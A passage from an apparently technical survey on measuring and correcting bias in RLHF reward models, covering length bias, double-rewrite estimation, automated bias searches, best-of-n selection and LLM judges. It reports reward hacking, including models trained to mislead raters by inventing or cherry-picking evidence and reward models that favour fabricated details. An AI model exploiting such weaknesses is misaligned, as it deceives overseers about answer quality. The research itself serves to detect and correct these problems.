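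Over 100 random splits, the corrected routers got more benefit from the same number of calls to the expensive model than routers trained on the uncorrected mixture. The advantage was clearest with few trusted labels. Pooling the two kinds of label helped little even with 1,000 trusted labels. With only 100 trusted labels, they make up 2% of the pool, so a router trained on the mixture mostly learns the preference labels' bias.

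These comparisons hold fixed the share of queries sent to the expensive model, so a uniform bonus has no effect on them. If the preference labels overstated Gemini's advantage by 0.3 on every query, the order of the queries would stay the same, and the same ones would go to Gemini. The improvement therefore probably comes from bias that varies between queries. A developer who knows what share of queries the expensive model should handle can correct for a uniform bonus by adjusting the threshold, but a developer who relies on the scores to decide that share can't.

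The trusted labels in this test also came from GPT-5-mini, so any bias that persisted when the model followed the physicians' criteria would count as quality. The experiment covered only one pair of models, which differ greatly in size, but a style bonus matters most between models that are close in quality. The method also needs trusted and preference labels on similar kinds of queries. Trusted labels for exam questions alone would not show how inaccurate preference labels are for requests for advice.

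## Testing for bias by editing one feature at a time

A reward model can give longer answers higher scores without responding to length, because the longer answers may be better. To test whether length itself raises the score, researchers have a language model lengthen or shorten an answer, then score both versions with the reward model. The main difficulty is that the language model usually changes other things too, such as spelling and tone.

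### Why a correlation is not enough

Comparing the average scores of answers with and without a feature can misstate the feature's effect, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call the difference between the averages the naive estimate. Suppose that 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct, and that a reward model gives 3 points for correctness and nothing for length. Long answers then score 0.6 points higher on average. If the reward model also took 0.6 points off every long answer, the naive estimate would be zero, hiding the penalty. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not correct either error.

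Ordinary test sets contain patterns like this. *UNMASK* (2026), an automated search for shortcuts in text data, found that in the safety part of RewardBench 2, virtually every apologetic refusal was the preferred answer. A reward model that scored only safety would therefore give apologies high scores on that data.

A correlation can also have the opposite sign from the effect of an edit. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues measured a rank correlation of +0.27 between length and the scores of the Llama-based Skywork model, but that model became less accurate when they lengthened correct mathematics solutions. Both results could be right because the two measurements used different texts, but the correlation did not reveal the penalty for added length.

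Some researchers still rely on correlations. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) measures sensitivity to length by a reward model's average score at each length and counts a nearly flat line as success. A flat line is a good sign only if answers of different lengths are equally good.

### The average treatment effect

The quantity of interest is how much the score would change if an answer gained the feature and stayed the same in every other way. Write $y(1)$ for the version with the feature and $y(0)$ for the otherwise identical version without it. The average treatment effect is

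$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big].$$

The term comes from causal inference, where the treatment might be a drug. A patient either took the drug or didn't, and similarly, an answer normally exists in only one version.

The average treatment effect can hide a difference between the effect of adding a feature and the effect of removing it. Suppose 30% of answers contain a list. Removing the list lowers those answers' scores by 1 point, while adding one to the other answers raises their scores by 0.2. The average treatment effect is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, which matches the effect in neither group. Reber and colleagues found that the two effects can differ substantially in real reward models. The effect of adding lists is the relevant one for a developer who worries that training will add them.

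### Rewriting an answer twice

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, builds approximate pairs in four steps:

1. Label each answer by whether it has the feature.
2. Have a language model add or remove the feature, with an instruction to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o.
3. Have the same language model reverse that change.
4. Score the two rewrites, subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it, and average the differences.

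The first rewrite is $y'$ and the second is $y''$. If the original answer $y$ has the feature, the difference is $r(x,y'') - r(x,y')$. If it doesn't, the difference is $r(x,y') - r(x,y'')$. Neither formula uses the original's score. A single-rewrite estimate would skip the third step and use $y$ in place of $y''$.

One test checked whether a film review scores differently if it starts with a vowel. A review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then restored "It was great to see" but kept the corrected spelling, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero.

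### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the edit. If both rewrites correct typos and each gains 2 points as a result, the gains cancel. But if lengthening an answer introduces mistakes that lower its score by 0.3 points and shortening it introduces none, RATE underestimates the effect of length by 0.3 points.

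In one clear failure, a rewrite meant to change an answer's sentiment also changed its meaning. To make the answer negative, GPT-4o replaced "is able to" with "unable to" in a description of what a criminal justice degree can do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the edit. The second rewrite doesn't correct for the change in meaning, because only the negative version says that the degree can't do these things. The false claim, rather than the negative tone, could have caused the drop.

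RATE's other assumption is that the side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Suppose tidy formatting adds 1 point to a long answer and 0.2 to a short one. Both rewrites are tidy, so the score gap between the long and short ones is 0.8 points larger than it would be between two untidy answers. RATE then measures how length affects the scores of text written by GPT-4o, which may differ from how it affects the scores of the original answers.

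### Checks where the answer is known

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues put typos only into film reviews that started with a vowel, then scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. The first letter shouldn't affect the score. As they raised the share of misspelled words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

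They also used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because the length of a review should barely affect whether the classifier calls it positive. They selected more than 9,000 reviews in different proportions, so that the share of positive reviews that were long ranged from half to all. The naive estimate rose as the correlation between length and positive sentiment increased. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but became increasingly negative, and RATE's estimate didn't change.

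In a third check, Reber and colleagues estimated how helpfulness, which ought to raise the score, affected scores from the reward model ArmoRM. As they made helpful answers more likely to be complex, the naive estimate grew while RATE's stayed almost constant.

These checks are convincing about correlations in the test data, but they are a fairly weak test of the first assumption, because GPT-4o has no obvious reason to correct more typos when it removes an initial vowel than when it adds one. Lengthening and shortening differ more from each other, since lengthening requires new text that may be useful, repetitive or wrong.

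### How much length bias is real

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models of the time and estimated a much smaller effect of length than the naive estimate. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models, OffsetBias, had been designed to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. By RATE's estimate, OffsetBias improved less on length than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

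Eight randomly chosen examples from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, show how the estimates differ. In one, an uncapitalised post about video games scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, but the score only fell to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again. Most of the rise therefore came from something other than length, probably the tidier writing. The longer text scored higher in all eight comparisons between an original and its first rewrite, by an average of 0.019. It scored higher in five of the eight comparisons between the two rewrites, by an average of 0.002.

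Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewrite, with nearly the same instructions, and still found an effect. Their four reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of human raters chose it in only 33.7%. With about 100 pairs, 60.1% may be only two standard errors above an even split, but the 26-point gap from the human figure is much harder to attribute to chance.

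| Test | Reward models | Text | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | FsfairX, OffsetBias, ArmoRM | Reddit explanations and film reviews | Lengthen or shorten, then reverse | Effect much smaller than the naive estimate |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Four trained on an earlier Skywork dataset | GPT-4o's answers to one-sentence questions | Lengthen, then shorten | Longer version wins 60.1% of pairs |
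| Fein and colleagues | DeBERTa and four newer models | School mathematics solutions | Lengthen once, to nearly three times the length | DeBERTa favours length, the others penalise it |

The first two results are compatible. If score differences are roughly normal, a 60% win rate corresponds to an average difference of a quarter of their standard deviation. An effect that small could easily be much smaller than a naive estimate and still decide many close comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured only the effect of lengthening, while Reber and colleagues averaged it with the effect of shortening.

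The mathematics test is harder to compare because it has no second rewrite. The small Llama model that padded the solutions added mistakes, but it may also have tidied the solutions, which could explain part of DeBERTa's gain. Having the same model shorten the padded solutions again would show how much of each change came from length. The tests also differ in what the new text adds, since padding a finished proof adds nothing, while GPT-4o could explain more when it lengthened a Reddit post about solid-state drives.

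A correlation between score and length is therefore poor evidence of length bias, and published figures based on one probably overstate the bias. Current reward models may still respond to length. The RATE result covers only a few older models, and an average near zero could also result from opposite effects canceling out, such as a reward for useful detail and a penalty for padding.

The within-prompt correlation is useful for forecasting how much best-of-n sampling will lengthen answers, even if the reward model responds only to correctness. The treatment effect helps show whether the extra length is an artefact or a by-product of choosing better answers.

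### Searching for unknown biases

RATE can only test features that someone has thought of. Wang and colleagues automated the search for new features and applied it to the Llama-based Skywork model, using 20 topics such as Python debugging and requests for medical advice. For each topic, six open models answered invented prompts. A language model then read groups of answers with their scores and listed features that were more common in the high-scoring answers.

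Each feature on the list then went through an editing test, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging the versions with and without it. After each round, the search dropped a share of the features with the smallest gains in score or the least dislike from Claude, then kept those with the best combinations of the two. A feature that lowered the score could therefore survive an early round if Claude strongly disliked it. A language model wrote four variations on each survivor, and the process ran for five rounds. The table follows one feature through its successive variations on political questions.

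| Feature added | Average change in score | Claude's win rate for the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search tested two features that lowered the score before it reached triple spaces, which raised it. A person who checked only typos would therefore have concluded that the reward model handled sloppy text correctly. Triple spaces also raised the score on most, but not all, other topics that called for conversational text.

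The search produced 17 candidates on seven of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues retested them on new prompts, using three language models to make the edits, and ten held up. One of the ten, on questions about made-up events, was an invented quotation from a named official. This led the researchers to test a broader feature, false but plausible details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points on average, which is equivalent to a 93% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. Claude preferred the version with invented details only 16% of the time.

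To find out what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted known biases. They added a bonus to a reward model's score if an answer opened with a word like "Sure", used section headings or contained a list, plus random noise to imitate everything else that affects scores. The language model could often name the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal among the answers. Each condition had only ten trials, so the detection rates are rough. The later rounds of variation mattered because none of the ordinary answers on political questions contained triple spaces.

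*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain why one answer outscored another. It tests each explanation by adding the behaviour it names to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, then trains the model on the successful explanations. For RM-Mistral-7B, the trained model's explanations included padding, polished language, repeating the user's details back, broadening the scope and assertive wording. Even after training, both edits moved the score as predicted for only 38% to 48% of explanations, depending on the models involved.

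### Side effects and the need for a baseline

Wang and colleagues compared each edited answer with the original, so the side effects that RATE tries to cancel could have affected their results. They told the editing models to leave existing mistakes alone, and they used three different models, which makes it less likely that one model's quirk affected every edit. But some edits have side effects whichever model makes them. Many of the original answers were short refusals, such as "I can't help with that". Adding an invented quotation or a suggestion to see a therapist makes a refusal longer and less abrupt, so the reward model might have favoured any extra sentence.

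A harmless sentence of the same length would be a simple control. In the test of invented details, Wang and colleagues told the editing models to preserve the answer's length and whether it refused, so changes in either are less likely to explain the result. The test of triple spaces is the cleanest because the words stay the same.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that without a baseline, a model's sensitivity to rewording can look like bias. They studied language models answering questions, not reward models. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence in each question changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. When they added paraphrase baselines to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect. The same method did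 detect gender bias in guesses about people's occupations.

Counting how often an edit reverses a reward model's choice can overstate bias, because any edit will reverse some choices between outputs with similar scores. Averaging the signed score differences is safer, since random changes in both directions cancel out. RATE adds another safeguard by comparing two texts that have both been through the rewriting model.

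### A response is not always a mistake

RATE found that helpfulness raises the reward model's score, as it should. The same calculation would also measure the effect of length, flattery or correct grammar, but it wouldn't show whether that effect is desirable. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which measures "sensitivity, not appropriateness".

One of *RewardExplainer*'s examples shows why the distinction can be hard to draw. The original answer gives an expected accuracy of around 70% for an updated model, and the edited one adds that this is likely "with roughly 80–90% confidence". The edited answer is better and deserves a higher score if the extra figure rests on evidence, but it is worse if the language model made the figure up. The score could rise in either case, so a higher score doesn't show whether the edit improved the answer.

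Someone therefore has to supply a standard of quality from outside the test. *RewardExplainer* relied on GPT-5.5 to decide which behaviours looked like biases, and Wang and colleagues relied on Claude and a final check by hand. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked human raters, who often disagreed about length. The reported agreement rate implies that all three raters chose the same version in only about 14 of the 89 pairs that had a majority. The human preference for shorter answers is informative as an average over many pairs, but it gives little reason to call the reward model wrong about any particular pair.

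## Checking reward scores against independent measures of quality

Editing tests show which features raise a score, but not whether higher-scoring answers are better. Questions with checkable answers give the most reliable independent measure of quality, but they cover only a few of the kinds of requests people make. Human raters and language models can judge almost any answer, but they may favour the same features as the reward model.

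### Tasks with checkable answers

The simplest test is to sample many answers to a question with a known solution, have the reward model pick one, and check whether it is correct. The accuracy of the picks means little without a comparison. Picking at random shows the language model's accuracy without selection. A majority vote, which returns the most common final answer, shows how much a developer could gain without a reward model. Counting a question as solved if any sample is correct gives the highest accuracy that any method of picking from those samples could reach.

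Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, reported all of these for 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the first sample in place of a random pick.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
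| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2 | 49.7 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 72.7 |
| Best available answer | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, expresses such results as recovery, the share of the possible gain that a selector achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the pick} - \text{quality of a random pick}}{\text{quality of the best available} - \text{quality of a random pick}}.$$

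On average, the reward model recovers 18% of the possible gain, barely more than the 16% for voting. On MATH500 it recovers 1%. The possible gain is somewhat overstated, because three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice and a policy that guesses will sometimes pick the right option in 100 attempts.

Recovery is closely related to the within-prompt correlation between score and quality. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and a harmless style feature, the winner's expected quality was $m_n/\sqrt{1+b^2}$ and perfect selection would give $m_n$, so recovery is $1/\sqrt{1+b^2}$, which equals that correlation. Landesberg's data roughly fit this. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and its scores had a correlation with reference labels of 0.47 when pooled over prompts but 0.27 within prompts. Choosing answers by these scores recovered 21%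 of the possible gain. Part of the loss came from ties, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of comparisons. Scalar reward models rarely produce ties, so they should lose less of the gain to them.

In mathematics, choosing the most common final answer by vote is often more accurate than choosing the answer a reward model scores highest. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) paired two reward models with three small language models on MATH500, drawing 128 answers per question. Voting was more accurate in five of the six pairings, by up to 9 percentage points, although one of the five differences was within the margin of error. The scores still held useful information, because combining them with the vote could improve accuracy. With ArmoRM and Llama 3.1 8B, the top-scoring answer was right 51.6% of the time and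 the most common answer 60.7%, but adding up the scores for each final answer and choosing the one with the largest total raised accuracy to 62.9%.

A poor reward model can also beat voting if the policy is usually wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separated school mathematics questions by whether most of the 32 sampled answers were correct. Voting succeeded 99.7% of the time when most were correct and 19.3% of the time otherwise, slightly less often than random picking at 21.7%.

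The effect of reward scores on accuracy also depends on the number of samples. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats the scores of right and wrong answers as two distributions. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, and pairwise benchmarks roughly measure how often this happens. With many samples, the outcome depends on the highest scores in each group. Suppose scores are normally distributed, right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and half the samples are right. Choosing the higher-scoring of two samples raises accuracy from 50% to 60.5%. By about 54 samples, however, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores as high on average as the highest-scoring right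 one, and with enough samples the chosen answer is nearly always wrong.

Yano and colleagues give a formula for the crossing point, $\exp\big((\mu_c-\mu_w)^2/2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2\big)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations for correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. In this example it gives 7 samples, which is far too low because the formula's approximation overstates how extreme the best score in a small batch is. Running the check at the $n$ the system will use is safer than extrapolating.

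Comparing a reward model's picks with random picks can reveal that the model has learned to recognise who wrote an output. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs of captions for the same image, in which a caption from a public dataset was always preferred to the policy's own. The trained reward model could distinguish human-written captions from model-written ones. When it chose among 16 captions, its picks mentioned objects missing from the image more often than random picks did in all four settings. In one setting, the rates were 43.2% for its picks and 38.4% for random picks.

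Most requests have no answer key. Where one exists, checking only the final answer ignores the explanation, so an output with bad reasoning can be marked correct, and a good solution is marked wrong if a length limit cuts it off before the answer. A reward model that gives flattery a large bonus may also look harmless on algebra problems, where flattery rarely comes up.

### Controlling for length and style

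For open-ended requests, the usual alternative is to ask people which of two answers they prefer, without telling them which model wrote which. Even so, raters may still favour long or heavily formatted answers. Two well-known rankings use regression to estimate how the models would compare if their styles matched.

AlpacaEval has a language model judge each competitor's answers against those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model is competing, how much longer its answer is, and how difficult the request is. It then sets the length difference to zero and predicts the win rate. This length-controlled win rate is now the benchmark's main figure. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged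 only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression on visitors' votes, which gives each model a single strength score. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added the differences between the two responses in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, so that style could account for some of the wins. Length had by far the largest effect. With style controlled, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The site has since made the style-controlled ranking its default.

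Both corrections can remove real quality. Suppose models A and B answer 200 requests. On half of them, the answers are equally long and raters split evenly. On the other half, A's answer is longer because it includes a necessary step that B omits, and raters prefer it 80% of the time. A's raw win rate is 65%. Because A wins more often only where its answers are longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length and gives A a length-controlled win rate of 50%. The result would also be 50% if the extra text were padding that raters happened to like, and in that case the correction would be right.

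Telling these cases apart requires a separate measure of quality. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine language models score answers to 596 prompts and asked trained human raters to score the same answers. The language models gave longer answers higher scores, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores. Subtracting the effect of length alone would therefore have removed differences that people also noticed. However, the human raters may also have given some credit for padding, in which case controlling for their scores would hide a bias they share with the language models.

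### When people approve wrong answers

Human approval can rise while correctness stays the same. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers that 7-billion-parameter models gave before and after PPO training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

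For the reading task, the researchers tried a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
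| Reading, Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, simple unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so an increase means its wrong answers became more convincing. On the reading task, the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence. Raters did little better than guessing on that task even before training, which is unsurprising because they had only three minutes for such a long passage.

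In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and reported major bugs that made the RLHF set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In the version on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, they add that they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

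Wen and colleagues' numbers are weak evidence of what ordinary RLHF does, because the reported bugs concern how the models learned to write wrong answers that raters would approve. The numbers are still a useful warning about raters, since people with little time approved many of those answers. A developer can measure this problem by mixing in questions with known answers and counting how many wrong answers the raters approve.

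### Other models as judges

Language models can judge far more answers than people can, but a judge that shares the reward model's bias will make the same mistakes. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found a similar language bias in prompted judges and in reward models, so comparing their scores would not reveal it. On safety items, for example, GPT-4.1-mini gave some of its highest scores to text in Hindi and Hebrew and some of its lowest to text in English.

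Judges from different families can also accept the same wrong answers. One experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The required answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers that the model judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers accepted by other judges also rose, from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. All three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, whereas about 497 would be expected if their errors were independent.

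The judge's method mattered more than its model family. When Zhou told a judge to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, compared with 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Committing first works only on problems that the judge can solve. The judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, so there is less room for error when the policy is usually right. With reasoning allowed and accuracy at 84%, the gap between judged and true accuracy was about 9 points.

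Judges may also favour their own writing. To separate this from real superiority, Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimated a regression that, leaving out constants for each judge and each aspect of quality, has the form

$$\text{judge's score} = \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma \times \text{own answer} + \lambda \times \text{same family} + \text{error}.$$

The "own answer" term is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is how much higher a judge scores its own answers than others that people rated equally. The "same family" term does the same for answers from related models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. These effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores were between 0.9 and 1, and the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude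 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the self-preference.

Noise in the human scores could produce some of this pattern. Suppose a judge's own answers really are 0.1 better than the others, and half the variation in human scores within each group is noise. The noise halves the estimated $\beta$, so the regression attributes only 0.05 to quality and the other 0.05 to self-preference, even if the judge is fair. Strong models would then appear to favour themselves and weak ones to mark themselves down, which is roughly what the study found. The results held when scores from other families' judges replaced the human ones, which is somewhat reassuring. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preference for the older Claude models is also harder to explain by noise.

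Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measure self-preference on verifiable tasks without a quality score. On questions that the judge answered wrongly, they measure how often it prefers its own wrong answer to a right one. They then replace its answer with another model's wrong answer and repeat the comparison. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference, because a judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

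On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance of winning, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. About two fifths of the apparent favouritism was therefore real, though this estimate rests on only 20 questions. Llama 3.2 3B had an apparent rate of 30.6%, but it slightly disfavoured its own wrong answers compared with those of other models. Across 37,448 comparisons, including open-ended tasks, about 90% of the measured self-preference also appeared with other models' answers. The remaining self-preference was clearest in larger models and on MMLU, where Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

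These experiments used prompted judges, but the same design would work for a scalar reward model. A developer could measure how often the reward model scores wrong answers above right ones, and compare the rate for wrong answers from its base model with the rate for wrong answers from other models. A higher rate for the base model's answers would suggest a preference for the reward model's own lineage, while equal rates would suggest poor judgement.

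### Diagnosing a preference for one model

Suppose a reward model scores language model B's answers an average of 0.5 points higher than language model A's over 1,000 ordinary requests. B uses more headings and sounds more confident. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts from this lead that raters would prefer B's answer 62% of the time.

The developer has a language model rewrite A's answers in B's style and then rewrite the results back into A's style, as in RATE. The versions in B's style score 0.3 points higher than those rewritten back into A's style. If the rewriting didn't change the content, style explains about 0.3 points of the 0.5-point difference.

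Next, both models answer 1,000 questions with known answers, and each gets about 70% right. B's answer scores 1.6 points higher on average when only B is right, and A's scores 1.0 higher when only A is right. Let $c$ be the points added for a correct answer and $b$ the points added for an answer from B. Then $c+b=1.6$ and $c-b=1.0$, so $c=1.3$ and $b=0.3$. This value of $b$ matches the result of the editing test, which makes it less likely that B's explanations deserve the extra points.

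Blind raters with enough time to check the facts then compare the original answers to the 1,000 requests. They prefer B's answer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the result is inconsistent with both no difference and the full 0.5-point lead. The same result from only 100 comparisons would be consistent with either. The raters prefer B by a similar margin when both answers are in the same style, so headings and confidence don't explain their preference.

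Finally, a reward model with a different base model and different training data also scores B higher, but by a smaller margin. Most likely, B's answers to these requests are slightly better, by about 0.2 points, and the original reward model adds about 0.3 points for style.

| Test | Artefact | Real difference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving A's answers B's style | Closes the gap | Leaves the gap | Closes part of it |
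| Checkable questions | B is right no more often, but gets a bonus among equally correct answers | B is right more often and gets no bonus | B is right more often and also gets a bonus |
| Blind raters | No preference | Prefer B about as much as the scores predict | Prefer B by less than the scores predict |
| Reward model of another lineage | Little or no lead for B | Similar lead | Smaller lead |

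In practice, these checks may disagree. If B does no better on checkable questions and raters have no preference, but changing the style doesn't remove B's lead in reward score, the lead probably comes from a feature that the edits missed. If accuracy is equal but raters clearly prefer B, it could be that B explains things better or that it is more persuasive, and giving raters more time to check would help show which. If B is right less often and both the raters and the second reward model still prefer it, they probably share the first reward model's bias, and on factual requests the answer key should override them.

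## Correcting the score and limiting reliance on it

A developer who finds that a reward model adds points for length or confidence can correct the scores or give them less influence over which output is chosen. Correcting the scores usually requires knowing which feature inflates them. Reducing their influence is possible without knowing this, but it leaves the bias in place and can lose some of the benefit of selecting among outputs.

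### Adding training pairs

One way to correct the score is to add training pairs that separate a feature, such as length, from quality. A developer can have a language model pad an answer without improving it, then label the original as better than the padded version. If two versions differ only in a feature that neither helps nor hurts, they should be labeled a tie. A reward model trained on these pairs is less able to fit the data by rewarding the feature itself.

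RRM, the method of Liu, Xiong and colleagues, borrows answers from other prompts, so it needs no rewriting. If the prompt is about car tyres, an answer about tyres beats one about income tax, however long or well formatted the tax answer is. Two borrowed answers count as a tie. This makes length and bold type poor predictors of which answer wins. Borrowed answers probably do little to reduce sycophancy, since an answer about income tax neither agrees nor disagrees with someone asking about tyres.

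In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of pair on five finished reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks for detecting a preference for superficial features. Fine-tuning on borrowed answers raised average accuracy by 4.2 to 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 to 4.2 points for rewritten ones. But rewritten pairs made one reward model less accurate on two of the three benchmarks. The team used both methods as baselines for its own technique, so a developer who tuned them carefully might get better results. Adding too many pairs can also reverse a bias, as may have happened with length in the newer reward models.

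### Fitting the link between length and score

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, the method of Huang, Qiu and colleagues, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat b\big(\ell(y)\big),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length and $\hat b$ is the score that answers of that length typically get. The method estimates $\hat b$ by locally weighted regression, or LOESS. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight, and reads off the line's value.

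Suppose a 400-word answer scores 3.2 and a 100-word answer scores 2.4. If the fitted values at those lengths are 2.5 and 1.2, subtracting them gives corrected scores of 0.7 and 1.2, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The correction takes little compute and needs no preference labels, but it treats any average rise in score with length as bias, even where longer answers are better.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) use a fitted curve to retrain the reward model instead of subtracting the curve from its scores. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model. A small neural network then learns to predict the score from length alone. Finally, the reward model trains further on the loss

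$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big) + \big|\rho(r, f(\ell))\big|,$$

where $f$ is the fitted curve and $\rho$ is the correlation between the curve and the scores. The left-hand term keeps the reward model predicting preferences, and the other pushes its scores away from the curve. The two networks take turns every eight steps, because the curve has to keep up with the changing scores.

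The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line for short answers, flattened for medium ones and became erratic for long ones. A fixed penalty per word would therefore be too small for short answers or too large for longer ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with the annotators.

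| Reward model | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| FiMi-RM | 71.2% | 67.4% | 69.0% |

The overall drop may not mean the model got worse. Annotators chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs, and if some of those choices came from habit, a corrected model should disagree with them. But training that discarded real evidence of quality could produce the same numbers. Zhao and colleagues report that the corrected model also reduced verbosity and improved length-controlled win rates in best-of-8 and DPO. Length control can itself remove real quality, so these win rates don't show which explanation is right.

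### Removing a direction from the activations

Many reward models calculate the score as $r = w \cdot h + c$. Here $h$ is the activation vector, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, and $w$ holds the weights of the final layer. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a bias. They collect the activations for texts with a feature ($h^+$) and without it ($h^-$), then subtract the averages and scale the result to length 1:

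$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}.$$

To correct a score, they remove the part of the activations that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

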